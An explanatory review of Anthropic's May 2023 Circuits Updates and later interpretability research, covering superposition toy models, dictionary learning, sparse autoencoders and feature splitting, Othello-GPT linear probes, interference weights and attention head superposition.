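# Anthropic's Circuits Updates of May 2023: the notes and what became of them

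## What was the May 2023 update, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* is a web page of short research notes about the inner workings of neural networks. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it on 24 May 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team's research site. Chris Olah, Josh Batson and Shan Carter edited it, and each note lists the people who wrote it. This team practises interpretability as a kind of reverse engineering, in which researchers work out what a trained network computes, and how, from the numbers inside it.

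The team asked readers to treat the results like those of a colleague who shares early experiments "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", and warned at the foot of the page that mistakes were very possible. Some notes came from work the team expected to publish within months, while others were minor points that would probably never become a paper. A few of the notes contain no experiments. A claim in the May update therefore deserves less confidence than the same claim in a finished paper by the same people.

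Eight notes cover the team's own work:

- *Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning*: the team's plan for finding the concepts inside a trained network.
- *Features as The Simplest Factorization*: a proposed definition of "feature", based on how much information it takes to describe the activations.
- *Dictionary Learning Worries*: reasons why the standard algorithms may solve a slightly wrong problem.
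- *Fractional Dimensionality and "Pressure"*: an observation that tiny networks form neater geometry when more features compete for room and training lasts longer.
- *The "Two Circle" Phenomenon in Memorization*: an oddity in networks with two hidden dimensions, whose data points sometimes settle on two circles of different radius.
- *Weight Superposition*: some algebra for the connections between features that share space.
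- *Attention Head Superposition*: small transformers that spread one job over several attention heads.
- *Feature Manifold Toy Model*: an experiment with features that lie around a circle instead of being separate items.

The rest of the page has a digest of comments on older papers, a list of the team's recent publications and a long review of other groups' work. Nearly everything in the eight notes requires familiarity with one earlier paper, on superposition, and some vocabulary.

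### Activations, features and attention heads

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, then turns that list into another, layer after layer. The numbers at each layer are called that layer's activations. A list of 512 activations is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and most of the reasoning in this field is about the geometry of such spaces.

In many layers each number belongs to one neuron, and these numbers would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that some neurons do, such as those in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a high activation is not enough to tell which of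 them the input contained.

One way around this is to look for directions instead of neurons. A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ in activation space, and when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Elhage and colleagues stress that a feature may still be a very complicated function of the input, because only the step from features to activations is linear. They add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They had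 no firm answer to what features are. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron, and by May 2023 the team was writing that it did not really know what a feature is.

To follow two of the notes, a reader also needs to know the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one activation vector for each token position. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has two circuits that can be studied separately. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the vector $x_i$ at the current position with the vector $x_j$ at each position available to the head, and computes a score $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ that determines how strongly the head attends to that position. The OV circuit ("output" and "value")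 computes what the head passes on, $W_O W_V x_j$. Because this second expression doesn't contain $x_i$, the current token can affect which positions the head attends to, but not what information the head takes from a given position. The note on attention heads is largely about how small networks get around this limit.

### Superposition in the 2022 toy model

If features are directions, a space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 that are exactly perpendicular to one another. Superposition is the idea that networks store more features than that by letting the directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too.

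Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would accept this cost, using a model so small that they knew the true features in advance. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ artificial features. Each is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

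Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden number. Without superposition, the network represents only one feature, with $W = [1, 0]$. With superposition, it represents both, with $W = [1, -1]$, so the first feature raises the hidden number and the second lowers it. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the reconstruction before the ReLU is $(0.8, -0.8)$. The ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, so the output $(0.8, 0)$ matches the input exactly. The output is wrong only when both features are active at once. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 give $h = 0.3$ and an output of $(0.3, 0)$.

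This is why superposition is useful when inputs are sparse. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the chance that a feature is active, and suppose both features matter equally. A network that ignores the second feature and always guesses its average has an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. The superposed network with zero offsets has an expected error of $p^2/3$, because it errs only when both features fire. Its error is lower whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and about nineteen times lower at $p = 0.05$. The ReLU is essential because without it the spurious $-0.8$ would stay in the output. Elhage and colleagues found that the purely linear version of the model never gains from superposition and keeps only the $m$ most important features.

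With more room the trained networks produced more elaborate arrangements, such as five features at the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions. To describe these, Elhage and colleagues gave each feature a fractional dimensionality,

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. It measures how much of a dimension the feature has to itself. Opposite pairs like the one above score 1/2, triangles 2/3 and pentagons 2/5, and the trained features clustered at such values instead of spreading evenly. The team suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" outside the toy setting.

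Other versions of the model were closer to real networks. In one that also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, features lined up with individual neurons when inputs were dense, but as inputs became sparser the neurons became polysemantic, each responding to several features. This may explain the polysemantic neurons in language models. A network with 40 hidden neurons also learned to compute absolute values for more features than it had neurons, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. These results did not show that large networks do the same. By May 2023 the team had run several experiments on real models and called the results interesting but inconclusive.

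The practical worry was safety. To claim that a network contains no mechanism for deceiving its users, one would like to go through all its features, and superposition hides the list. Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways out:

1. Train models without superposition. In the toy model a penalty on the size of the hidden activations is enough, but for a fixed number of neurons they expected a large loss of performance.
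2. Leave the model alone and decode it afterwards with dictionary learning, which searches for a set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them.
3. Combine the two, by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then decoding the rest. A small reduction should be nearly free, they reasoned, because a trained network sits where slightly more or slightly less superposition barely changes its error.

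In the May update, the team committed to the second approach. The update came eight months after the toy-model paper and four months after *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, which used the same tiny networks to study overfitting. The approach produced its first major result in October, when *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer.

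In *Interpretability Dreams*, a companion essay published the same day as the update, Olah (2023) described what the team hoped to do once superposition was solved. They wanted to group features into families, find structures that recur across networks, and perhaps one day support claims such as "a model will never lie". Olah called all of this extremely speculative.

### Othello and the question of directions

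The update's review of outside work ranges from how language models retrieve facts to why some networks suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data. One item concerns the linear representation hypothesis, which underlies the team's own work. The team conceded that the hypothesis was an assumption that nobody knew to be true.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues had produced what looked like a counterexample. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which placing a disc flips any enemy discs trapped in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions, but the network's top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when trained with a quarter of all possible games left out, which rules out simple memorisation.

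Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the activations, to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only use directions, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers then altered the activations until the nonlinear probe indicated a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board. So the network seemed to use a representation of the board that was not made of directions.

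Neel Nanda replied by labelling discs according to whether they belong to the player about to move, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which grew out of the reply, reports that a linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" reaches 99.6% accuracy, while one for "black, white or empty" reaches only 75%. The earlier linear probe failed because a direction that means "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next, and a fixed linear readout cannot swap its answer every turn. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations also flipped a disc in the network's internal board. After such edits the predicted moves contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without edits and 0.12 with the older, more complicated method.

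Anthropic called the exchange "perhaps the strongest evidence yet" for the hypothesis in Karl Popper's sense, since the hypothesis had made a prediction that went against the evidence at the time and the prediction came true. That reading is fair but slightly generous, because the hypothesis does not specify in advance which features a network has, so a failed linear probe can always mean that somebody chose the wrong labels. The editing experiment shows that the network uses these directions, so the Othello result is more than a convenient relabelling. However, the result comes from one small network playing a game with a well-defined, fully known state. Even there, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board.

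Later work has strengthened the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board representations in seven language models trained on the game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a baseline that accounts for who placed each disc but not for any flips. The linear black-and-white probe does worse than this baseline (74% against 80%), but the linear mine-and-theirs probe does far better than its corresponding baseline (99% against 81%).

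### Using one AI to explain another

The other item concerns scale, since a model can have millions of neurons, too many to study by hand. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had just published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activations on them and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

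The Anthropic team welcomed this as a proof of concept but had two reservations. The method doesn't address superposition, so polysemantic neurons remain poor units to explain. The team also doubted that safety audits of AI systems should depend on trusting another AI. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah argued that there might be clever ways around the problem of trust, but that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods, and so much less useful as a separate check. Olah preferred interpretability that humans could do themselves, or that AI could speed up while humans verified the important parts, but granted that full automation might prove necessary.

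Interpretability practice has become much more automated. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists Anthropic posts on AI agents that carry out alignment audits (July 2025) and on training Claude to translate its internal state into plain language (May 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well two sets of features described a conversation. Olah's objection about trust still largely applies, because better explanations from a model are not by themselves a reason to believe it.

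### The series that followed

The May update was the first of a series. A second appeared in July 2023, and after a gap the series resumed in January 2024. RSS Parrot lists nineteen issues of *Circuits Updates* up to 30 June 2026. The September 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes them as monthly, but RSS Parrot shows none between November 2025 and the start of June 2026. The request to treat the results as a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting still appeared, word for word, in June 2026.

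At least one other laboratory says it borrowed the format. In April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) introduced a set of research snippets from Google DeepMind's interpretability group as "inspired by the Anthropic team's excellent monthly updates". The group also adopted Anthropic's disclaimer, asking readers to treat the snippets like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting, and added that it expected to be wrong about at least some of them.

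## Can dictionary learning find a model's features, and how many are there?

The Anthropic team settled on dictionary learning after concluding from quick experiments that superposition had no easy fix. Three linked notes in the May update set out the plan and its difficulties. The team was building the infrastructure for a large, systematic test, and hoped either to find superposition in real models or to get strong evidence against this way of decoding them. Some early decompositions gave activations that were easy to explain, but Anthropic had no evidence that they were more than "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others". Researchers were still arguing in late 2026 about whether such decompositions were more than that.

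Dictionary learning starts from a table of activations $A$, with one row per data point and one column per neuron, and looks for two tables whose product reproduces it:

$$A = SD$$

Each row of $D$, the dictionary, is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one. Each row of $S$, the sparse code, lists how strongly every feature is active on one data point, and nearly all of its entries should be zero. Classical algorithms alternate between searching for a sparse code for each data point with $D$ fixed and using those codes to improve $D$. Both steps require a lot of computation, as *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) points out.

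These algorithms can't determine the number of features. $D$ has one row per feature and $S$ has one column per feature, so someone has to choose the number before running the algorithm. If it is too low, some features go missing or have to share a direction, and if it is too high, the algorithm may split a true feature into several parts.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, three researchers outside Anthropic, had already run into this problem with a simpler tool. Their *Minor sparse coding update* describes experiments with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while keeping few hidden units active. The SAE's output weights correspond to $D$ and its hidden activations to $S$. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the hidden activations, pushes most of them to zero. On toy data with known features, an SAE with suitable settings recovered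 those features. The researchers measured this by averaging each true feature's similarity to the closest learned direction.

Nobody can compute that score for a real model, because the true features are unknown. Sharkey and colleagues therefore looked for indirect signs of the right dictionary size, such as whether some units never fire and whether the same directions appear in larger dictionaries. On a real language model, these signs looked substantially different from the toy case. In early 2023 the researchers tried again with a much smaller six-layer model and listed what 31 randomly chosen features responded to. Some features responded to something clear, such as Greek letters or commas after numbers, but the researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic.

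### Features as the simplest factorization

The second note proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", which would settle both what a feature is and how many there are. The simplest factorization is the one that takes the least information to store. A bigger dictionary takes more information to store, but it may allow sparser codes, which take less.

A simplified calculation, not Anthropic's own, shows the trade-off. Suppose there are 10,000 data points in 32 dimensions, each built from 3 of 64 true directions, and every stored number takes 8 bits. Each point then needs about 15.3 bits to record which 3 directions are active, since there are 41,664 possible triples, and 24 bits to record how strongly each is active.

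| Directions in the dictionary | Active per point | Bits for $D$ | Bits for $S$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 8,192 | 2,560,000 | about 2.57 million |
| 64 | 3 | 16,384 | 393,000 | about 410,000 |
| 128 | 3 | 32,768 | 424,000 | about 457,000 |

The true dictionary size takes the fewest bits. With only 32 directions, every point needs all of them, and with 128, the extra directions add bits without making the codes any sparser. But if certain features nearly always occurred together, a dictionary of 128 could give the common pairs their own directions and need only 2 active per point. That would take about 323,000 bits, fewer than the true dictionary.

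Anthropic's actual measure, "total information", sets the number of bits for each entry by how common its value is. The team sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and treated the share of entries in each bin as a probability $p$. Each entry contributes its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, and the total is the sum over all entries of $S$ and $D$. If 95% of a code's entries are zero, each zero adds only 0.07 bits, while an entry in a bin that holds one in a thousand entries adds about 10.

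To test the measure, the team made sparse vectors, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover the originals with a classical algorithm, varying both the dictionary size and the L1 penalty. They plotted reconstruction error against total information. The solutions "bounced" when the dictionary size matched the true number of factors, and solutions of that size gave the best combinations of low error and low information. The similarity score of Sharkey and colleagues was also best at that size.

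The team wrote that finding such a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. The team had built a definite number of features into the synthetic data, so the test shows that total information can detect such a number where one exists, but not whether a language model has one.

### The switch to sparse autoencoders

In the third note, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah worried that standard dictionary learning solves a subtly different problem from the one in interpretability. They saw this as a reason to prefer SAEs, which they credited with "only finding true features". But the team had found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to their settings than the classical algorithms, and wanted a method with the strengths of both. Henighan and Olah also expected correlated features to cause trouble for any method.

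By October the team had chosen SAEs anyway. Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One was that an SAE can train on billions of data points. The other was that classical methods might be "too strong". Recovering a sparse code exactly from a compressed vector is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and a neural network certainly doesn't. A powerful search might therefore find features that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder does roughly what a network layer does, one matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, so it should have about the same power to separate features. This is a reasonable argument for ruling out features that a layer couldn't read, but it doesn't show that any layer reads the rest.

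The team had also given up on training models without superposition, because such models can still have polysemantic neurons. The paper illustrates this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, each followed by its own correct token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the network can predict that input's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two inputs, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

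The SAE in the paper computes feature activations $f_i$ from an activation vector $x$ and rebuilds $x$ from the feature directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. The team applied it to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% when the activation is strong. No single neuron picks out Arabic script in this way. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91. Across the dictionary, the median correlation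 between a feature and its best match in the other transformer was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The total-information measure failed on a real model, where it generally did not track how interpretable the features seemed or how sparse they were. An SAE with hundreds of features active on each input could reconstruct the activations so accurately that its total was lower than that of a sparser SAE with larger errors. The team relied instead on inspecting features by hand, checking how often they fired, measuring reconstruction error and testing methods on toy models.

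Another attempt to find a natural number of features had a similar result. The team applied dictionary learning to tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, hoping to find an "elbow", a point beyond which extra features barely reduce the error. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that it had found no elbow. The features were interpretable, and most looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit. But a low error required either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once. The templates could have been clusters of similar images rather than units of the network.

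### Feature splitting

*Towards Monosemanticity* offered a reason why the number of features is hard to determine. A single feature in a small dictionary can split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In the dictionary with 512 features, one feature covers base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three for base64, which respond to letters, digits, and base64 that encodes readable text. The one with 16,384 has many more. One of their larger dictionaries contains over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

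Some of these distinctions affect the network's predictions. For instance, the base64 digit feature predicts the same next tokens as the letter feature, except that it rarely predicts another digit. This is correct, because the tokenizer usually merges two digits in a row into one token. But features also merge as dictionaries grow, so the splits don't form a tidy tree.

The authors conjectured that an ideal set of features exists, with related ones packed closely together, and that a small dictionary recovers a coarser version of it. If so, getting the number of features right matters less than it had seemed in May. They also allowed that finding the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed problem.

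Larger experiments didn't settle the question. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired on a large sample of text. In the toy experiments of Sharkey and colleagues, dead features had suggested that a dictionary was too big. They are an unreliable sign of that at this scale, because faulty training can also cause them, and Anthropic had spent months looking for ways to revive them.

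### Are these the model's own units?

Most SAE research judges SAEs by how well they reconstruct a model's activations and how well a language model can explain their features. Two sets of experiments give reason to distrust both measures. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs on the trained models. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores do separate trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. A likely explanation for the similar scores is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves much of that structure, so a feature for one word is easy to find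 and explain. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The loosest version still left room for learning, though. Each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough for a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target that was originally perpendicular to it. This version lost only about 6% of the explained variance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that high scores are easy to get than that SAEs learn nothing.

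Their synthetic test is harder to dismiss. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the best design found 43% and the others found 7–9%. The features found were nearly all common ones.

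Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size is the right one in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured. The researchers then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many features could be broken down into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, was a mixture of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

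The L1 penalty helps explain why. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six features needs two to describe a blue square, but a dictionary of nine colour-shape combinations needs only one. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, which hides the fact that the network represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete, that the features of large ones are not atomic, and that the choice of size is subjective.

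Description length could in principle penalise such combinations, and it has come back in a more careful form. The idea is older than the May update: *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) used it to choose dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply it to SAEs, but compare only dictionaries that reach the same reconstruction error. This avoids the comparison that had misled the earlier measure. The cost per input is at most about

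$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the average number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits per activation, and $D$ is now the number of features in the dictionary. An existing SAE for GPT-2, with 25,000 features, 65 active and 7 bits each, costs 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly costs 5,376. For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits. That figure seems to multiply two terms that the formula adds, and the formula itself gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still wins, but by much less, and it has the advantage of reproducing only 93% of the variance.

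Ayonrinde and colleagues also work out when splitting is worthwhile. Take two features that are each active 10% of the time. Giving their combination a third direction always lowers $L_0$, so a sparsity penalty always favours it. But if the features are independent, the description gets slightly longer, from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input, whereas if they coincide 90% of the time it shrinks to about 0.60 bits, which justifies the split. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used pen strokes, while sparser dictionaries stored whole digits and denser ones stored dots. This is encouraging, but the GPT-2 comparison covers only one SAE and two extremes, so it doesn't establish the best size for a language model.

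Later theory suggests that correlation is the difficulty, as Henighan and Olah had feared. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition under which dictionary learning recovers features stably. Roughly, switching one feature off must leave the others free to take their full range of values. Independent features meet this condition, but nested concepts don't, because when "animal" is off, "bird" must be off too. SAEs tend to split features in these nested cases.

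The best evidence in favour of SAE features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026). *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes that a fixed set of basic features exists and shows that larger SAEs should then recover more of it, starting with the features most common in the training data. If so, small dictionaries should share many features with all larger ones, SAEs trained on different data should agree on what is common in both, and a large enough SAE should contain both a broad feature and its narrower versions. All three predictions held for SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors. This counts against the view that features break into fragments as dictionaries grow. It also fits the synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues, in which the features that SAEs found were the common ones. If the theory is right, there may well be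 a true number of features, but we can't learn it from an SAE that has found only the common ones.

Even a stable feature could reflect the structure of the data rather than the network's computation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. For example, a network could represent animals with fifty variables such as size and neck length, and an SAE might still find "giraffe" and "elephant" features. Interventions partly address this worry. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they forced the feature on after a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script instead of more numbers. These results show that the direction affects the model's output, but a "giraffe" direction might pass the same test even if the network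 computed with size and neck length.

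## Can weights and attention heads be in superposition too?

Even a complete and correct list of features would not explain how a network computes one layer's features from another's. The weights and attention heads do that computation, and two notes in the May update extend the idea of superposition to them. The note on weights is a few lines of algebra by Chris Olah. The note on attention heads reports an experiment, but within two months its authors doubted their interpretation of the results.

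### How weights share space

Suppose two neighbouring layers each store more features than they have dimensions. Let $v_j$ be the direction of feature $j$ in the first layer and $u_i$ the direction of feature $i$ in the second, all of length one. If every feature had a dimension to itself, a large table of ideal weights $W^*$ would connect the layers, with $W^*_{ij}$ as the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$. The real network has only a smaller matrix $W$, which acts on directions. A matrix that turns $v_j$ into $u_i$ is the outer product $u_i v_j^\top$, because $u_i v_j^\top v_j = u_i$. Adding up all the connections gives the map that Anthropic proposed:

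$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

To recover the connection from feature $l$ to feature $k$, one feeds in $v_l$ and measures the output along $u_k$:

$$u_k^\top W v_l = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(u_i\cdot u_k)(v_j\cdot v_l)$$

The term with $i=k$ and $j=l$ is the ideal weight. Every other term is interference, and its size depends on the product of two overlaps, one in each layer.

Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, and both layers use the same directions. The ideal weights copy each feature to itself, so $W^*$ is the identity. Any two different directions have a dot product of $-1/2$. The connection from a feature to itself should be 1, but it is $1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5$, because the weight for each of the other two features adds $(-1/2)(-1/2)$. The connection between two different features should be 0, but it is $-1/2 - 1/2 + 1/4 = -0.75$.

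The first result is what the note calls constructive interference. Two negative overlaps multiply to a positive number, so the three wanted weights reinforce one another, whereas overlap between features had always seemed harmful. The interference in the second result is harmful because switching on one feature pushes the other two down. A ReLU hides this if only one feature is active, but not if two are.

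### Interference weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) returned to the problem because it blocks one of the field's larger goals, which is to read a network's weights like a program, for all inputs at once. The obvious approach is to multiply the matrices that lie between features to get virtual weights, the effective connections between those features. But many of these virtual weights may be by-products of superposition. Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace the computation on a single prompt, mainly to avoid these by-products.

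The researchers reused the 2022 toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and treated $W^\top W$ as a table of connections that should ideally be the identity. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the wanted weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the unwanted weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. That would make the two kinds easy to tell apart. But in a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and trained to imitate a random circuit, the wanted and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would lose real connections and keep some false ones.

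One can define interference as the difference between the observed and ideal weights, or as any weight whose removal doesn't make the network worse. The second definition doesn't require knowing the ideal weights, but applying it takes a lot of compute because the number of weights to test grows with the square of the number of features.

Compressed sensing is a family of methods that recover a sparse signal from a few measurements. Using it to recover the ideal weights would require the map from ideal to actual weights to be linear. The May note assumed that it was, but Olah and colleagues came to doubt this. In their counterexample, the network must double each of two features, which are stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. The May formula gives a weight of $2\cdot1\cdot1 + 2\cdot(-1)(-1) = 4$, but a weight of 2 is enough for both features. They suggested that in some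 cases the true map may be closer to a maximum than a sum. The 1.5 in the triangle example is the same kind of overshoot.

### "IN" and "utions"

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They replaced its neurons with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, and computed the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This produced about 331 million weights, because each pair now had its own weight instead of sharing a space of 256 dimensions.

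The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". On the direct path from "IN" to the output, however, the largest virtual weight favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths suppress "utions". The example is persuasive partly because the weight connects two tokens, so a badly trained dictionary of features can't be the cause.

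Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight on effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN". The most effective weight from "IN" was to "T", followed by "E", and both are sensible continuations. Size isn't always misleading, though, since the largest weights for one feature that responds to Chinese text were also very helpful. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range.

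Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.011 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), from about 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, some seventeen times the model's parameter count. With only 1% kept, about as many weights as the original transformer has parameters, performance fell badly.

A better score for choosing weights would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average effect. The researchers estimated that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the benefit, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the units they used to describe the model. For example, the simple rule that tokens which end words lead to tokens which begin them needs a separate weight for every pair of tokens, unless the description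 has a unit for each class. Some transcoder features were also polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too. On this evidence, interference is real, but removing it would not be enough to make the weights readable.

### The attention-head experiment

The other note proposed that attention heads can be in superposition, as neurons can. Its example was the skip-trigram, a rule written [A]…[B] → [C], which means that C is likely to come next if A appeared earlier and the current token is B. For instance, "Holmes" is likely to follow "Mr" if "Sherlock" appeared earlier.

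Some sets of skip-trigrams are "OV-incoherent", which means several current tokens attend to the same earlier token but call for different outputs. If "Sherlock" appears earlier in the text, the model should predict "Holmes" after "Mr" and "Watson" after "Dr". A single head attending to "Sherlock" would make both names more likely in both cases, because the output of its OV circuit doesn't depend on the current token.

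Anthropic's researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the networks spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition and warned that studying a head alone could be misleading.

They did not yet know what algorithm the heads were using. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes the algorithm for a simpler network with two heads and the rules [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5]. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if [0] had occurred earlier. Head 1 attends to [0] if there is one, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels head 0's prediction.

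| Current token | Earlier [0]? | Head 0 | Head 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | yes | raises [4] | writes nothing | predicts [4] |
| [2] | yes | raises [5] | writes nothing | predicts [5] |
| [1] | no | raises [4] | lowers [4] | no preference |
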